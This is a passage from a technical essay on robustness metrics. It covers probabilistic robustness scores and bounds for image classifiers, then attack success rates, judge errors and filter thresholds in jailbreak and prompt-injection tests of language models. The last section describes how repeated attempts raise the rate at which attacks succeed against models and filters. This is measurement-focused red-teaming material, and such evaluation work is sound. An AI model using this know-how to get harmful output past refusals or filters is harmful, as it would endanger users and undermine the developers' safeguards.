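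The effect of the choice of images also depends on the radius. Over all images, the noise-trained network scores about 85.6% against PGD's 82.1% at radius 0.08, but 77.5% against PGD's 81.0% at radius 0.1. PGD's lower clean accuracy puts it behind when the noise is mild but matters less when the noise is strong. The argument above against the bold hypothesis therefore applies only to mild noise.

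Published radii differ by even larger factors. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun used 2/255 in the voting experiment described earlier, while Robey and colleagues used 8/255 in their tests. On MNIST, Mu and Lim used 0.1 and Robey and colleagues used 0.3.

The safe inference for cutoffs does not carry over to radii, because a network with a higher score at a larger radius is not necessarily better at the smaller one. Worst-case accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, since the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. But a failure probability is an average over the neighbourhood, and it falls if the added region contains few errors. For example, the FGSM-trained network on SVHN had higher accuracy under noise than at radius zero. Accuracy usually declines with the radius, as in the table, but relying on this means making an assumption about the networks.

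The kind of noise also changes the score, even at the same stated radius. At radius 0.1, the standard network's mean perturbed accuracy is 61.65% under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.24% under Laplace noise. Laplace noise has more values near zero and more extreme values than Gaussian noise.

A difference in noise strength probably explains most of this. Uniform noise between −γ and +γ has a root-mean-square size of γ/√3, about 0.58γ. Suppose the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of γ, and the program clips values beyond ±γ to that limit. The clipped noise then has a root-mean-square size of about 0.72γ, 1.24 times that of the uniform noise. On this assumption, Gaussian noise at radius 0.08 is as strong as uniform noise at radius 0.099, and the measured accuracies agree closely.

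| Training | Gaussian noise, radius 0.08 | Uniform noise, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.88% | 61.65% |
| Random noise | 82.46% | 82.32% |
| PGD | 96.68% | 96.59% |

A linear classifier shows why the strength of the noise would matter more than its shape. Thousands of small independent changes add up to a nearly normal shift in the classifier's output, and the spread of that shift depends only on the variance of the noise. Deep networks are not linear, but these three seem to behave similarly. The same calculation would explain why a network trained on Gaussian noise withstood uniform noise better than one trained on uniform noise, by 85.32% to 70.48% at radius 0.12, since the Gaussian training noise was probably stronger.

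If this explanation is right, a reader can make scores measured under different kinds of pixel noise roughly comparable by matching the noise's standard deviations instead of its radii. That wouldn't work for rotations or blur, which change neighbouring pixels together.

### Settings chosen after the results

These choices let an author present the same two networks very differently while reporting only correct figures. In the results above, standard training leads PGD by seven points on all-image scores at κ = 0.1 and radius 0.03. PGD leads by four points if the total includes only correctly labelled images, and by 61 points on mean perturbed accuracy under Gaussian noise at radius 0.12.

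If an author tests several settings and reports the most favourable one, the published lead is biased for two reasons, the first of which is luck. Suppose two methods are equally good and the author compares them under twelve settings, the number of combinations of PRBench's four radii and three kinds of noise. If the errors were independent, the author's own method would lead by an average of 1.6 standard errors in its best setting. With a standard error of 0.2 points, that is a third of a point, which is larger than either difference between PGD and TRADES. The author would also have a 46% chance of finding at least one significant lead in one-sided tests at the 5% level.

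In practice, the bias from luck is smaller because the author uses the same images and networks in all twelve settings, so the errors are correlated. Retesting the chosen setting on new images would remove most of this bias.

Testing on new images does not prevent misleading comparisons when the difference between methods really depends on the settings. In Robey and colleagues' results, the standard network leads PGD by three points at κ = 0.1, and this lead would very probably appear again on new images. An author who reported only that cutoff would have a reproducible result, but readers would wrongly assume that the lead held at stricter cutoffs too.

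Settings can favour a method even if the author fixes them in advance. Robey and colleagues trained PRL on random perturbations and tested it on the same kind of noise at the same radius. That is reasonable if the network will be exposed to such noise in use, but it gives methods trained on random noise an advantage. In PRBench, the restricted mean perturbed accuracy of the CVaR network was within a point of PGD's at radius 0.03 but about 27 points lower at 0.12, which is well beyond the noise used in its training.

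There is no sign in the published tables that either group searched for flattering settings. Robey and colleagues reported all three cutoffs, and PRL led at each one. Zhang and colleagues used the same cutoffs. They also published clean accuracy beside the restricted scores, which makes the conversions above possible.

A score that combines many settings into one number still depends on the author's choices. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a composite score from seven measures, including clean accuracy, training time and two generalization errors. They scaled each measure so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1, then took a weighted sum. Adversarial methods scored highest with equal weights. The researchers tried other weights too, noting that a safety-critical application might put more weight on robustness against attacks and a consumer product more on clean accuracy.

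This kind of scaling makes the result depend on which methods are compared. At κ = 0.05, PGD leads TRADES by 0.05 points on CIFAR-10. The scores of all ten networks span 5.34 points, so the lead becomes about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. Without the standard, noise-trained and CVaR-trained networks, the span would shrink to 0.53 points and the same lead would become about 0.09.

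## Removing the helper parameters from the score

Mu and Lim proposed a way to compare papers that use different values of κ and α. Their method converts each score into a guaranteed minimum for the mean perturbed accuracy, which depends on neither parameter, and compares these minimums. They object that under existing practice an evaluator can inflate a score by choosing a higher κ or α.

The objection is mathematically sound, but there is less evidence that researchers have inflated scores this way. Mu and Lim cite PRoA as an example, but Zhang and colleagues kept the tolerance at 5% throughout that paper, and their error level had little effect on the scores.

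A probabilistic robustness score can also be higher than the mean perturbed accuracy. If every image has a failure probability of 0.1, every image passes at κ = 0.1 and the score is 100%, although the classifier gets 90% of the perturbed images right. When the failure probabilities are known exactly, the score can exceed the mean perturbed accuracy by at most κ.

In practice, the score is usually lower than the mean. Robey and colleagues published both numbers for 29 combinations of training method and dataset, and the mean was higher than the score at κ = 0.1 in 28 of them. The exception was their own method, PRL, on MNIST, which had a score of 99.27% and a mean of 99.25%. An image just over the tolerance adds nothing to the score but almost 0.9 of an image to the mean.

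### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim's name for the mean perturbed accuracy, tower robustness, comes from the tower law of probability. According to this law, an overall average equals the average of the averages within each group:

E[ E(b | a) ] = E(b)

The paper illustrates this averaging with a carnival game. A player gets machine A 40% of the time and machine B 60% of the time. Machine A pays $5 on average and machine B pays $4, so the expected payout is 0.4 × $5 + 0.6 × $4 = $4.40. For a classifier, each image's neighbourhood corresponds to a machine, and the accuracy within it corresponds to the payout.

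Adding random noise to every image blurs the distribution the images come from. Tower robustness, which is the mean perturbed accuracy, is also the classifier's ordinary accuracy on this blurred distribution, so the usual statistical tools for accuracy apply to it.

Before the term "tower robustness" was introduced, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) defined the corresponding error rate, one minus tower robustness, in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. Like Robey and colleagues, they compared each answer with the true label.

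### Deriving the bounds

Let M be the mean perturbed accuracy and S the true score at κ, meaning the share of images with p(x) ≤ κ. Each of these images has an accuracy of at least 1 − κ under perturbation, and the other images have an accuracy of at least zero. Therefore

M ≥ (1 − κ) S

For the upper bound, images within the tolerance have an accuracy of at most 1, and the rest have an accuracy below 1 − κ:

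M ≤ S + (1 − κ)(1 − S) = 1 − κ + κS

Mu and Lim derive the upper bound from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small. Here, the share of images with a failure probability of κ or more is at most the average failure probability divided by κ.

Both bounds follow from the area under the curve of scores from κ = 0 to κ = 1. An image with failure probability p passes at every cutoff from p to 1, an interval of length 1 − p, which is also the image's accuracy under perturbation. Averaging over all images shows that M is the area under the curve. A published score S is the height of the curve at one cutoff κ. The curve never falls, so the area to the right of κ is at least (1 − κ)S, which is the lower bound. The curve is at most S to the left of κ and at most 1 to the right, which gives the upper bound.

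An evaluator doesn't know S, only the share of images that passed the test. Let q be the average value of that share over repeated evaluations. With a and b again standing for the average chances that a non-robust and a robust image pass, the law of total probability gives

q = bS + a(1 − S)

Mu and Lim assume that both error rates, a and 1 − b, are below α. From this they obtain

(q − α)/(1 + α) < S < q/(1 − α)

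Substituting these limits into the bounds on M gives their final result:

(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α) < M < 1 − κ + κq/(1 − α)

Suppose paper A reports a score of 95% at κ = α = 0.1, and paper B reports 90% for another model at κ = α = 0.01. Paper A's lower bound is 0.9 × 0.85/1.1, or 69.5%. Paper B's is 0.99 × 0.89/1.01, or 87.2%, so its guarantee is stronger even though its reported score is lower.

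This does not show that paper B's model is more robust. Paper A's model might never fail on 95% of images and fail on a fifth of the perturbations of the rest, for a mean success rate of 99%. Paper B's model might never fail on 90% of images and always fail on the other 10%, for a mean of 90%. If the evaluators drew enough perturbations, both models would score very close to the published values. The upper bounds do not rule this out, because paper B's is 99.9% and paper A's is above 100%, which makes it uninformative.

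### A sign error

The lower bound in the paper contains a mistake. Solving the total-probability equation for S gives

S = (q − a)/(b − a)

Mu and Lim have b + a in the denominator, which is where the 1 + α in their lower bound comes from. A correct limit follows from the earlier result that false positives can lift the average score to at most S + α(1 − S). Since q cannot exceed this,

S ≥ (q − α)/(1 − α)

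The corrected bound on the mean is

M ≥ (1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 − α)

When κ and α are equal, this reduces to q − α. The upper bound stays the same, because it comes from the case where a is zero and the sign makes no difference.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| κ and α | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Published score | 95% | 90% |
| Lower bound as printed | 69.5% | 87.2% |
| Corrected lower bound | 85.0% | 89.0% |
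| Upper bound | 100% | 99.9% |

The printed bound is still valid, because it is lower than the corrected one whenever q exceeds α. But it is looser for larger α, and is 18% lower than the corrected bound at α = 0.1 but only 2% lower at α = 0.01. Correcting the sign reduces paper B's lead from almost 18 points to four, so the error caused most of the apparent difference between the guarantees.

Epidemiologists use the equation for S, which they call the Rogan-Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a test detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If 20% of a population tests positive, the estimated share of infected people is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 17.6%. In the robustness problem, being robust corresponds to being infected, and passing to testing positive. Epidemiologists can calculate a single corrected figure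 because they usually have estimates of both error rates, whereas a robustness evaluator gets a bound because only an upper limit on one of the rates is available.

### What the bounds assume

The exact test limits false positives, which is all the corrected lower bound requires. The upper bound also requires a limit on how often robust images fail the test, which it does not provide. Mu and Lim assume that the evaluator draws enough perturbations to determine whether each image is robust, and they give a formula for the number required. That number grows without limit as p(x) approaches κ, so no fixed sample size is enough for every possible image.

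If the evaluator draws too few perturbations, the upper bound can be wrong. Suppose every image has a failure probability of 0.05 and the evaluator uses 22 draws per image at κ = α = 0.1. All the images are robust, but only 32% pass on average. The formula then gives an upper bound of 93.6%, which is below the true mean of 95%.

The companion test, which flags images that appear to be over the tolerance, can avoid this problem. Let r be the share of images it flags. It wrongly flags at most a share α of the robust images, so S is at most (1 − r)/(1 − α). Replacing q with 1 − r thus gives an upper bound that holds for any number of draws, although it may be too high to be useful. The upper bound counts undecided images as passes, while the lower bound counts them as failures.

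The choice of test images also introduces error. The formulas use the long-run average q, but an evaluator observes the pass rate on one set of N images. Mu and Lim insert the observed rate without subtracting a margin for this difference, so their result is an estimate of the lower bound and can be too high by chance. With 10,000 independently drawn images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided margin of 1.2 points at 95% confidence. Subtracting it from the published scores lowers the corrected guarantees to 83.8% for paper A and 87.8% for paper B.

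### The experiments

Mu and Lim calculated their bounds for six training methods: standard training, PGD, TRADES, MART, CVaR and Small-Box. They used all 10,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with default values of κ = α = 0.1. Small-Box is a form of certified training, which aims to produce networks that a verifier can prove have no adversarial examples around many inputs. They present the experiments mainly as an illustration, because they consider the mathematics sufficient to establish the method.

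On CIFAR-10, CVaR had the highest lower bound, at over 90.6%, followed by PGD at slightly above 80%. These are the two bounds already compared with PRBench. On MNIST, every method except standard training and Small-Box had what Mu and Lim call a "pretty high guarantee".

The default settings and the printed formula cannot produce either CIFAR-10 figure. With κ = α = 0.1, a classifier that never makes an error has q = 1, and its lower bound is 0.9 × 0.9/1.1, or 73.6%. The corrected formula gives 90% for the same classifier, which is still below 90.6%. Mu and Lim varied both parameters but do not give the values used for the CVaR result in their text. For the printed bound to reach 90.6%, κ must be below about 0.094 and α below about 0.05, even with a perfect score. If they are equal, neither can exceed 0.033. At κ = α = 0.01, the network would need a score of at least 93.4% to reach that bound.

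The CVaR-trained network that Robey and colleagues tested could not have qualified for this guarantee. Its mean of 93.77% is high enough, but its scores of 91.45%, 90.63% and 88.55% keep (1 − κ)S at or below 90% for every possible κ, even with α set to zero. Mu and Lim must have tested a network with higher scores or calculated the figure in some other way.

Reducing κ also raised the lower bound more than reducing α did. A suggested explanation is that κ is more closely related to the proportion of adversarial examples. The two formulas give different predictions here, as shown by paper A's score of 95% with q held constant.

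| Settings | Printed lower bound | Corrected lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.1, α = 0.1 | 69.5% | 85.0% |
| κ = 0.01, α = 0.1 | 76.5% | 93.5% |
| κ = 0.1, α = 0.01 | 83.8% | 85.5% |

α has the larger effect in the printed formula, but κ has a much larger effect than α in the corrected one. The reported pattern therefore fits the corrected formula better. Mu and Lim's code may have had the right sign. Alternatively, reducing α may have made the networks lose many more passes than reducing κ did, which can happen with few draws per image. They don't report how many draws they used.

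Their observation that the upper bound probably decreases when either parameter grows is also hard to reconcile with the formula. If the evaluator raises α and keeps the same draws, q can only rise or stay the same, and dividing by the smaller 1 − α raises the bound further. Raising α could therefore lower the bound only if the number of draws also changed.

Small-Box allowed Mu and Lim to combine proofs with sampling. If a verifier proves that no perturbation within the radius causes an error, the image has a failure probability of zero. The share of images with such a proof is therefore already a lower bound on the mean perturbed accuracy. Sampling can improve this bound by adding information about the remaining images. Mu and Lim don't write out the combined formula, but if v is the proven share and q′ the score on the other images, the corrected version is

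M ≥ v + (1 − v)(1 − κ)(q′ − α)/(1 − α)

For example, suppose a verifier proves that 40% of the images are robust, and 80% of the others pass at κ = α = 0.1. The combined guarantee is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. Testing every image by sampling would give a score of 88% and a guarantee of 78%. The proofs add four points because the evaluator does not have to allow for errors on the proven images. When Mu and Lim combined the two methods in the experiments, Small-Box still had one of the lowest guarantees.

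### When guarantees rank models wrongly

Mu and Lim say that evaluators can choose convenient values of κ and α and then compare the guarantees. Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results allow a test of this because they include a direct estimate of the mean alongside the scores. The table treats each score as exact and multiplies it by 1 − κ, which gives the highest guarantee the score could support.

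| Training | Guarantee from κ = 0.1 | Guarantee from κ = 0.05 | Guarantee from κ = 0.01 | All three cutoffs combined | Estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.7% | 80.0% | 78.4% | 85.1% | 91.31% |
| TERM | 76.0% | 78.0% | 75.7% | 83.1% | 89.95% |
| PGD | 74.9% | 78.8% | 81.5% | 82.3% | 84.15% |
| PRL | 82.3% | 86.1% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 93.77% |

Standard training has a mean seven points higher than PGD's, but its guarantee at κ = 0.01 is three points lower. PGD also leads when we compare each method's highest guarantee across the three cutoffs, with 81.5% against 80.0%. Ranking the networks by guarantee would therefore favor the one with the lower mean.

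The guarantee is much closer to the mean for some networks than for others. At κ = 0.01, images with a failure probability above 1% count as zero. PGD loses little from this because few of its images are just above that level. The standard network loses more because many of its images fail on a few per cent of perturbations, and these count as zero even though the network classifies well over 90% of their perturbations correctly.

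The table also shows that tightening κ does not always improve the guarantee. For standard training and TERM, the guarantee rises as κ tightens from 0.1 to 0.05, then falls at κ = 0.01. Tightening κ raises the factor 1 − κ but may reduce the number of images that pass, and either effect can be larger. Mu and Lim's proposal weakens the incentive to choose a loose cutoff, because the factor 1 − κ penalizes it, but an evaluator can still search for the most favourable κ.

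Combining cutoffs gives a better bound, because several points on the score curve reveal more of the area under it. For the three cutoffs in the table, the bound is

M ≥ 0.04 S(0.01) + 0.05 S(0.05) + 0.9 S(0.1)

Each weight is the distance from its cutoff to the next one, or to 1 for the last cutoff. Ranking the four networks by their combined guarantees gives the same order as ranking them by their means. The two orders may differ for other networks, but the calculation is useful when a paper reports scores at several cutoffs and no mean.

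### Estimating the mean directly

An evaluator with access to the model has a simpler option. For each test image, draw one random perturbation, run the classifier on the result and record whether the label is correct. The share of correct labels is an unbiased estimate of M. With N images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a two-sided 95% margin of

√[ ln(2/0.05) / 2N ]

which is about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images. The method needs no κ and no per-image α. It does use a confidence level for the final estimate, but this only sets the width of the margin and can't raise the estimate itself.

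Mu and Lim acknowledge that a finite sample can give an unbiased estimate of the mean. They prefer bounds because they want to control the estimate's variance and give a stricter formal guarantee. But the variance is small with 10,000 test images. If the true mean is 94%, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points. The observed score q also has sampling error, and converting it into a bound does not remove that error.

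Direct estimation can also provide a formal guarantee. The next table shows the best case for each method, in which a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 images. For the two lower bounds, the table gives the minimum number of runs at which every image can pass, and does not account for sampling error in q.

| Method | Runs of the classifier | Guaranteed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected bound, κ = α = 0.1 | 220,000 | 90% |
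| Corrected bound, κ = α = 0.01 | 4.59 million | 99% |
| One perturbation per image, 95% confidence | 10,000 | 99.97% |

The advantage also holds for networks that make errors. For a network with PRL's mean of 93.77%, one perturbation per image would typically guarantee about 92.5% after subtracting the one-sided margin of 1.2 points. Any single published PRL score guarantees at most 87.7%, before allowing for sampling error.

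Wang and colleagues found that a single draw per image was often accurate enough for both training and evaluation, although one draw gives very little information about an individual image. They explain that errors in the estimates for individual images tend to cancel out when averaged over a large dataset, and that a small group of fragile images usually causes most of the failures. Confusing a failure probability of one in a million with one in ten thousand is a large relative error for a robust image, but it hardly affects the total.

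Extra draws on the same images help less than one might expect. The variance of the estimate with n draws per image is

Var(p)/N + E[ p(1 − p) ]/(nN)

Only the second term shrinks as n grows, because more noise draws on the same images don't show how the model performs on other images. If 10,000 images had the same mix of failure probabilities as the ten-image classifier from the earlier sections, the standard error would be 0.29 points with one draw per image and 0.18 with 100, a reduction of less than half for a hundred times as many classifier runs.

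The mean still depends on the radius, the kind of noise, and the images included. Wang and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in four ways and tested each version under weak uniform noise, with a radius of roughly 8/255, and under noise about three times as strong. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean under weak noise | Mean under strong noise | Accuracy under PGD attack |
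|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Weak noise | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Strong noise | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| PGD | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

The network trained on weak noise scored 4.3 points higher than the one trained on strong noise in the weak-noise test, but 13.9 points lower in the strong-noise test. Papers that report means at different radii are therefore no easier to compare than papers that use different cutoffs. At each strength, the network trained on matching noise scored about four points higher than the PGD network, which took around six times as much computation to train.

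The bounds are still useful when a reader has only a published score and cannot run the model. The reader can use them to work out what the score implies about the mean, though it often implies little.

### What a mean hides

The first section showed that a mean does not reflect how failures are spread over the inputs. Two face-recognition locks show why the spread can matter. Lock A fails on 1% of attempts for every user, while lock B always fails for 1% of users and never for anyone else. Both have a mean success rate of 99%. A user of lock A who tries twice is kept out only once in 10,000 times if failures on separate attempts are independent, but trying again never helps the users lock B rejects.

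A score with a cutoff can distinguish the locks, but which one scores higher depends on κ. Lock A scores 100% at κ = 0.01 and 0% at κ = 0.005, while lock B scores 99% at both.

The mean partly limits the spread. By Markov's inequality, a mean of 99% implies that at most 10% of inputs have a failure probability of 0.1 or more, so the true score at κ = 0.1 is at least 90%. At κ = 0.01, the same calculation gives only the trivial minimum of zero.

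Wang and colleagues used a medical example to argue that a mean can be the safer measure. Suppose a diagnostic network resists every perturbation on 80% of scans, but random noise from the imaging equipment often fools it on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that gives the right answer under 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it resists every perturbation on fewer scans. They were comparing the mean with worst-case accuracy, which ignores how badly a network does on the scans that fail. A probabilistic robustness score also ignores how badly a network does on images over the tolerance.

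They also proposed a more general average in which some errors count more than others. For a self-driving car, overlooking a pedestrian is far worse than braking for one who isn't there. In an experiment on MNIST, they multiplied the loss on images of the digit 8 by 100 and added Gaussian noise to the images. The weighted loss was several orders of magnitude higher for a network with standard training than for one trained with noise. Weights allow an average to reflect how serious different errors are, but they do not distinguish lock A from lock B if every user matters equally.

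One attempt by each of 10,000 randomly chosen users can't distinguish the locks either, because each lock would fail about 100 times. A second attempt by each user would distinguish them, since lock A would fail both times for about one user and lock B for about 100. In general, the share of inputs that fail on both of two independent draws estimates the average of p(x)², and subtracting the square of the average failure probability gives an estimate of the variance of p(x). An evaluator can therefore use two draws per input to measure how unevenly the failures are spread without choosing a cutoff, although the variance doesn't identify which inputs are responsible.

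## Language models: repeated attempts, judges and input filters

A second try can help the user of a face-recognition lock, but it helps the attacker when a language model is supposed to refuse harmful requests. Developers usually measure this kind of robustness by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful response, so a lower rate means a more robust model. The rate has no tolerance κ, but evaluators make similar choices when they decide how many attempts an attacker gets and how to tell whether a response is harmful. If a filter protects the model, its developers also decide how many harmless requests it may block.

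### How many attempts count

Suppose each attempt at a harmful request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m

At p = 1%, this is 63% for 100 attempts and 87% for 200.

An evaluator who counts a model as robust on a request only if all m attempts fail permits no errors. The model is more likely than not to resist all m attempts only if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 0.7/m, which is 0.7% for 100 attempts and 0.35% for 200. The number of attempts therefore works like a tolerance. In the exact test for images, the number of permitted errors grows with the number of draws, but here it stays at zero, so a larger m can only lower the reported robustness.

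Over a set of requests, the result also depends on how p varies from one request to another. Suppose model A gives a harmful response to 1% of attempts at every request, while model B always complies with 1% of requests and never with the others. With one attempt per request, both have a success rate of 1%. With 100 attempts, the rate is 63% for A and still 1% for B.

Published results fall between these extremes. Most come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads during a task. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card, or safety report, that the developer Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude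 Opus 5 compares several models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios. The last column of the table shows what the formula would give if every scenario were equally vulnerable.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
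| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

Every reported rate is below the rate the formula gives, most likely because the successes are concentrated in some scenarios. An evaluator therefore can't reliably calculate the success rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one.

Claude Opus 5's results on computer-use tasks are an extreme case. Shade, an automated attack tool, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. The attempts may also depend on each other. An attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed later, which can push the rate above what the formula predicts.

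The share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success can move in opposite directions. In a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, Anthropic added a filter that checks the material Claude Mythos 5 reads. The number of successful attempts fell from about 36 to 33 of 8,000, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be noise, but an evaluator could report that the filter helped slightly or that it made things worse, depending on which measure they used.

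The success rate can't fall as the number of attempts grows, so readers can sometimes compare models tested with different numbers of attempts. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than 15 attempts achieved against Claude Opus 5. Sol therefore had the higher rate at every number of attempts from one to 15 on this benchmark. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through public services that may have had some. This difference, if it had any effect, favoured the competitors.

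Some developers do not publish enough data for this kind of comparison. In a survey of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts in its coding and computer-use tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

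Mismatched numbers of attempts also affect research on attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and used an automatic scorer to choose the most harmful, but had generated only one response with the older method. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent responses is harmful. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the new method is better.

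Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B unmodified requests from another study and sampled 50 highly random responses to each. The model gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 31% for one response to each unmodified request and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, which it allowed about 50 attempts. The two groups used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the best method's apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

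### When the judge is wrong

Evaluators can check an image classifier's answer against a correct label. A language model's response has no such label, and people can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so evaluators usually have another language model, called the judge, decide whether each one is harmful. The judge makes mistakes, and every extra attempt is another chance for it to flag a harmless response.

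Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent. A model that never gives a harmful response would have a reported attack success rate of 2% with one attempt per request, 40% with 25 and 87% with 100.

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, used a rule that reduces this problem. They tested language models with small random changes to each request, such as altered characters, and generated k = 25 responses per request. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge flagged more than a share γ of the responses. This is the plug-in rule in another setting, since the model resists a request if the share of flagged responses is at most γ, just as an image passes if its share of errors is at most κ. But κ is the rate of real failures an evaluator will accept, while γ allows for the judge's mistakes.

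A larger γ reduces false positives (sets of 25 harmless responses that count as a success) but increases false negatives (sets that contain a harmful response but do not count). The next table shows the trade-off for the judge with a 2% error rate, assuming it recognizes every harmful response.

| Flags needed | γ | Harmless sets counted as successes | Missed sets with exactly one harmful response |
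|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 9% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1% | 92% |

If the rule requires two flags, it detects a single harmful response only when the judge also wrongly flags one of the other 24. A nonzero γ therefore works best when a vulnerable request produces several harmful responses.

To choose γ, three of the researchers labelled a sample of 1,220 data points by hand. For each kind of random change, they picked the value with the lowest average of the false-positive and false-negative rates. For random character edits, requiring only one flag gave 19.7% false positives and no false negatives. They chose γ = 0.08, which requires three flags and gave 4.9% false positives and 10.2% false negatives.

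Requiring three flags out of 25 responses instead of one reduced the false-positive rate from 19.7% to 4.9%, a much smaller reduction than independent mistakes would produce. If the mistakes were independent, a rate of 19.7% with one flag would mean the judge wrongly flags about 0.9% of harmless responses, and it would flag three or more of 25 only about 0.1% of the time. The measured rate was probably higher because a judge that misreads one response to a request often misreads similar ones too.

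With safety instructions in its system prompt, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 4.2% of unchanged requests. Character edits raised the success rate by 11.6 percentage points at γ = 0, but by only 5.1 points at the chosen γ. The judge had one chance to wrongly record a success on each unchanged request and 25 on each edited one, so its mistakes could account for some of the 11.6-point increase. The chosen γ set a stricter rule, which may also have missed some real successes.

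A much larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), found that most of one automatic judge's flags were wrong. Researchers used five attack methods on four models and collected responses that the judge had flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these responses and found 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper gives these counts but swaps the percentages.) On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

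Judges may do better than this on ordinary responses, since the sample excludes the plain refusals that the first judge had recognized as harmless. But an attack that generates many responses gives the judge many difficult cases, and one flag can be enough for the attack to count as a success. One method in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request. With that many attempts, even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would report a success against a perfectly safe model 63% of the time.

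The researchers propose multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. With a precision of 22%, a reported rate of 60% would become 13%. This correction doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed. It can also be too severe when a request has several flagged responses. If a request has ten flags, each with an independent 22% chance of being correct, there is a 92% chance that at least one is correct. The researchers also found that results were more reliable when they collected several flagged responses per request, which is consistent with Vega and colleagues' use of γ.

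Judge errors can distort comparisons between models even if each model gets only one attempt per request. Let t be the true success rate, c the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the reported rate is, on average,

c · t + f · (1 − t)

In their example, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the reported rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Equal overall accuracy on both models is therefore not enough to make the comparison fair.

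The equation has the same form as the disease-testing equation in the previous section. If people label a sample of responses from each model, the evaluator can estimate c and f and solve for t.

Even a perfect judge can't correct for badly chosen requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, taken from a published test set, with OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one of the requests would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable requests looks less robust, even though users should expect it to answer them.

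### The operating point of a filter

Many developers add a filter that scores how harmful each request seems and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stop more attacks but also refuse more harmless requests. A filter that blocks 90% of requests at random stops 90% of single attempts. A block rate is therefore not very informative unless readers also know what share of harmless requests the filter refuses.

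Evaluators can plot the share of attacks a filter blocks against the share of harmless requests it refuses, with one point for each threshold. This trade-off curve runs from blocking nothing to blocking everything. Random blocking gives a straight diagonal line between those two ends, and a useful filter's curve lies above it. The point for the chosen threshold is called the operating point. To compare two filters fairly, an evaluator can set both to refuse the same share of harmless requests and see which one blocks more attacks.

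Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used this approach for filters that protect Anthropic's models. In one experiment, they set each filter to refuse 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in the WildChat dataset and tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. At this setting, a small classifier that uses the protected model's internal activations let through about 1.4% of attacks.

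They also paid people to attack four complete systems. The oldest checked requests and responses separately, while the other three checked each response together with its request. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
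|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
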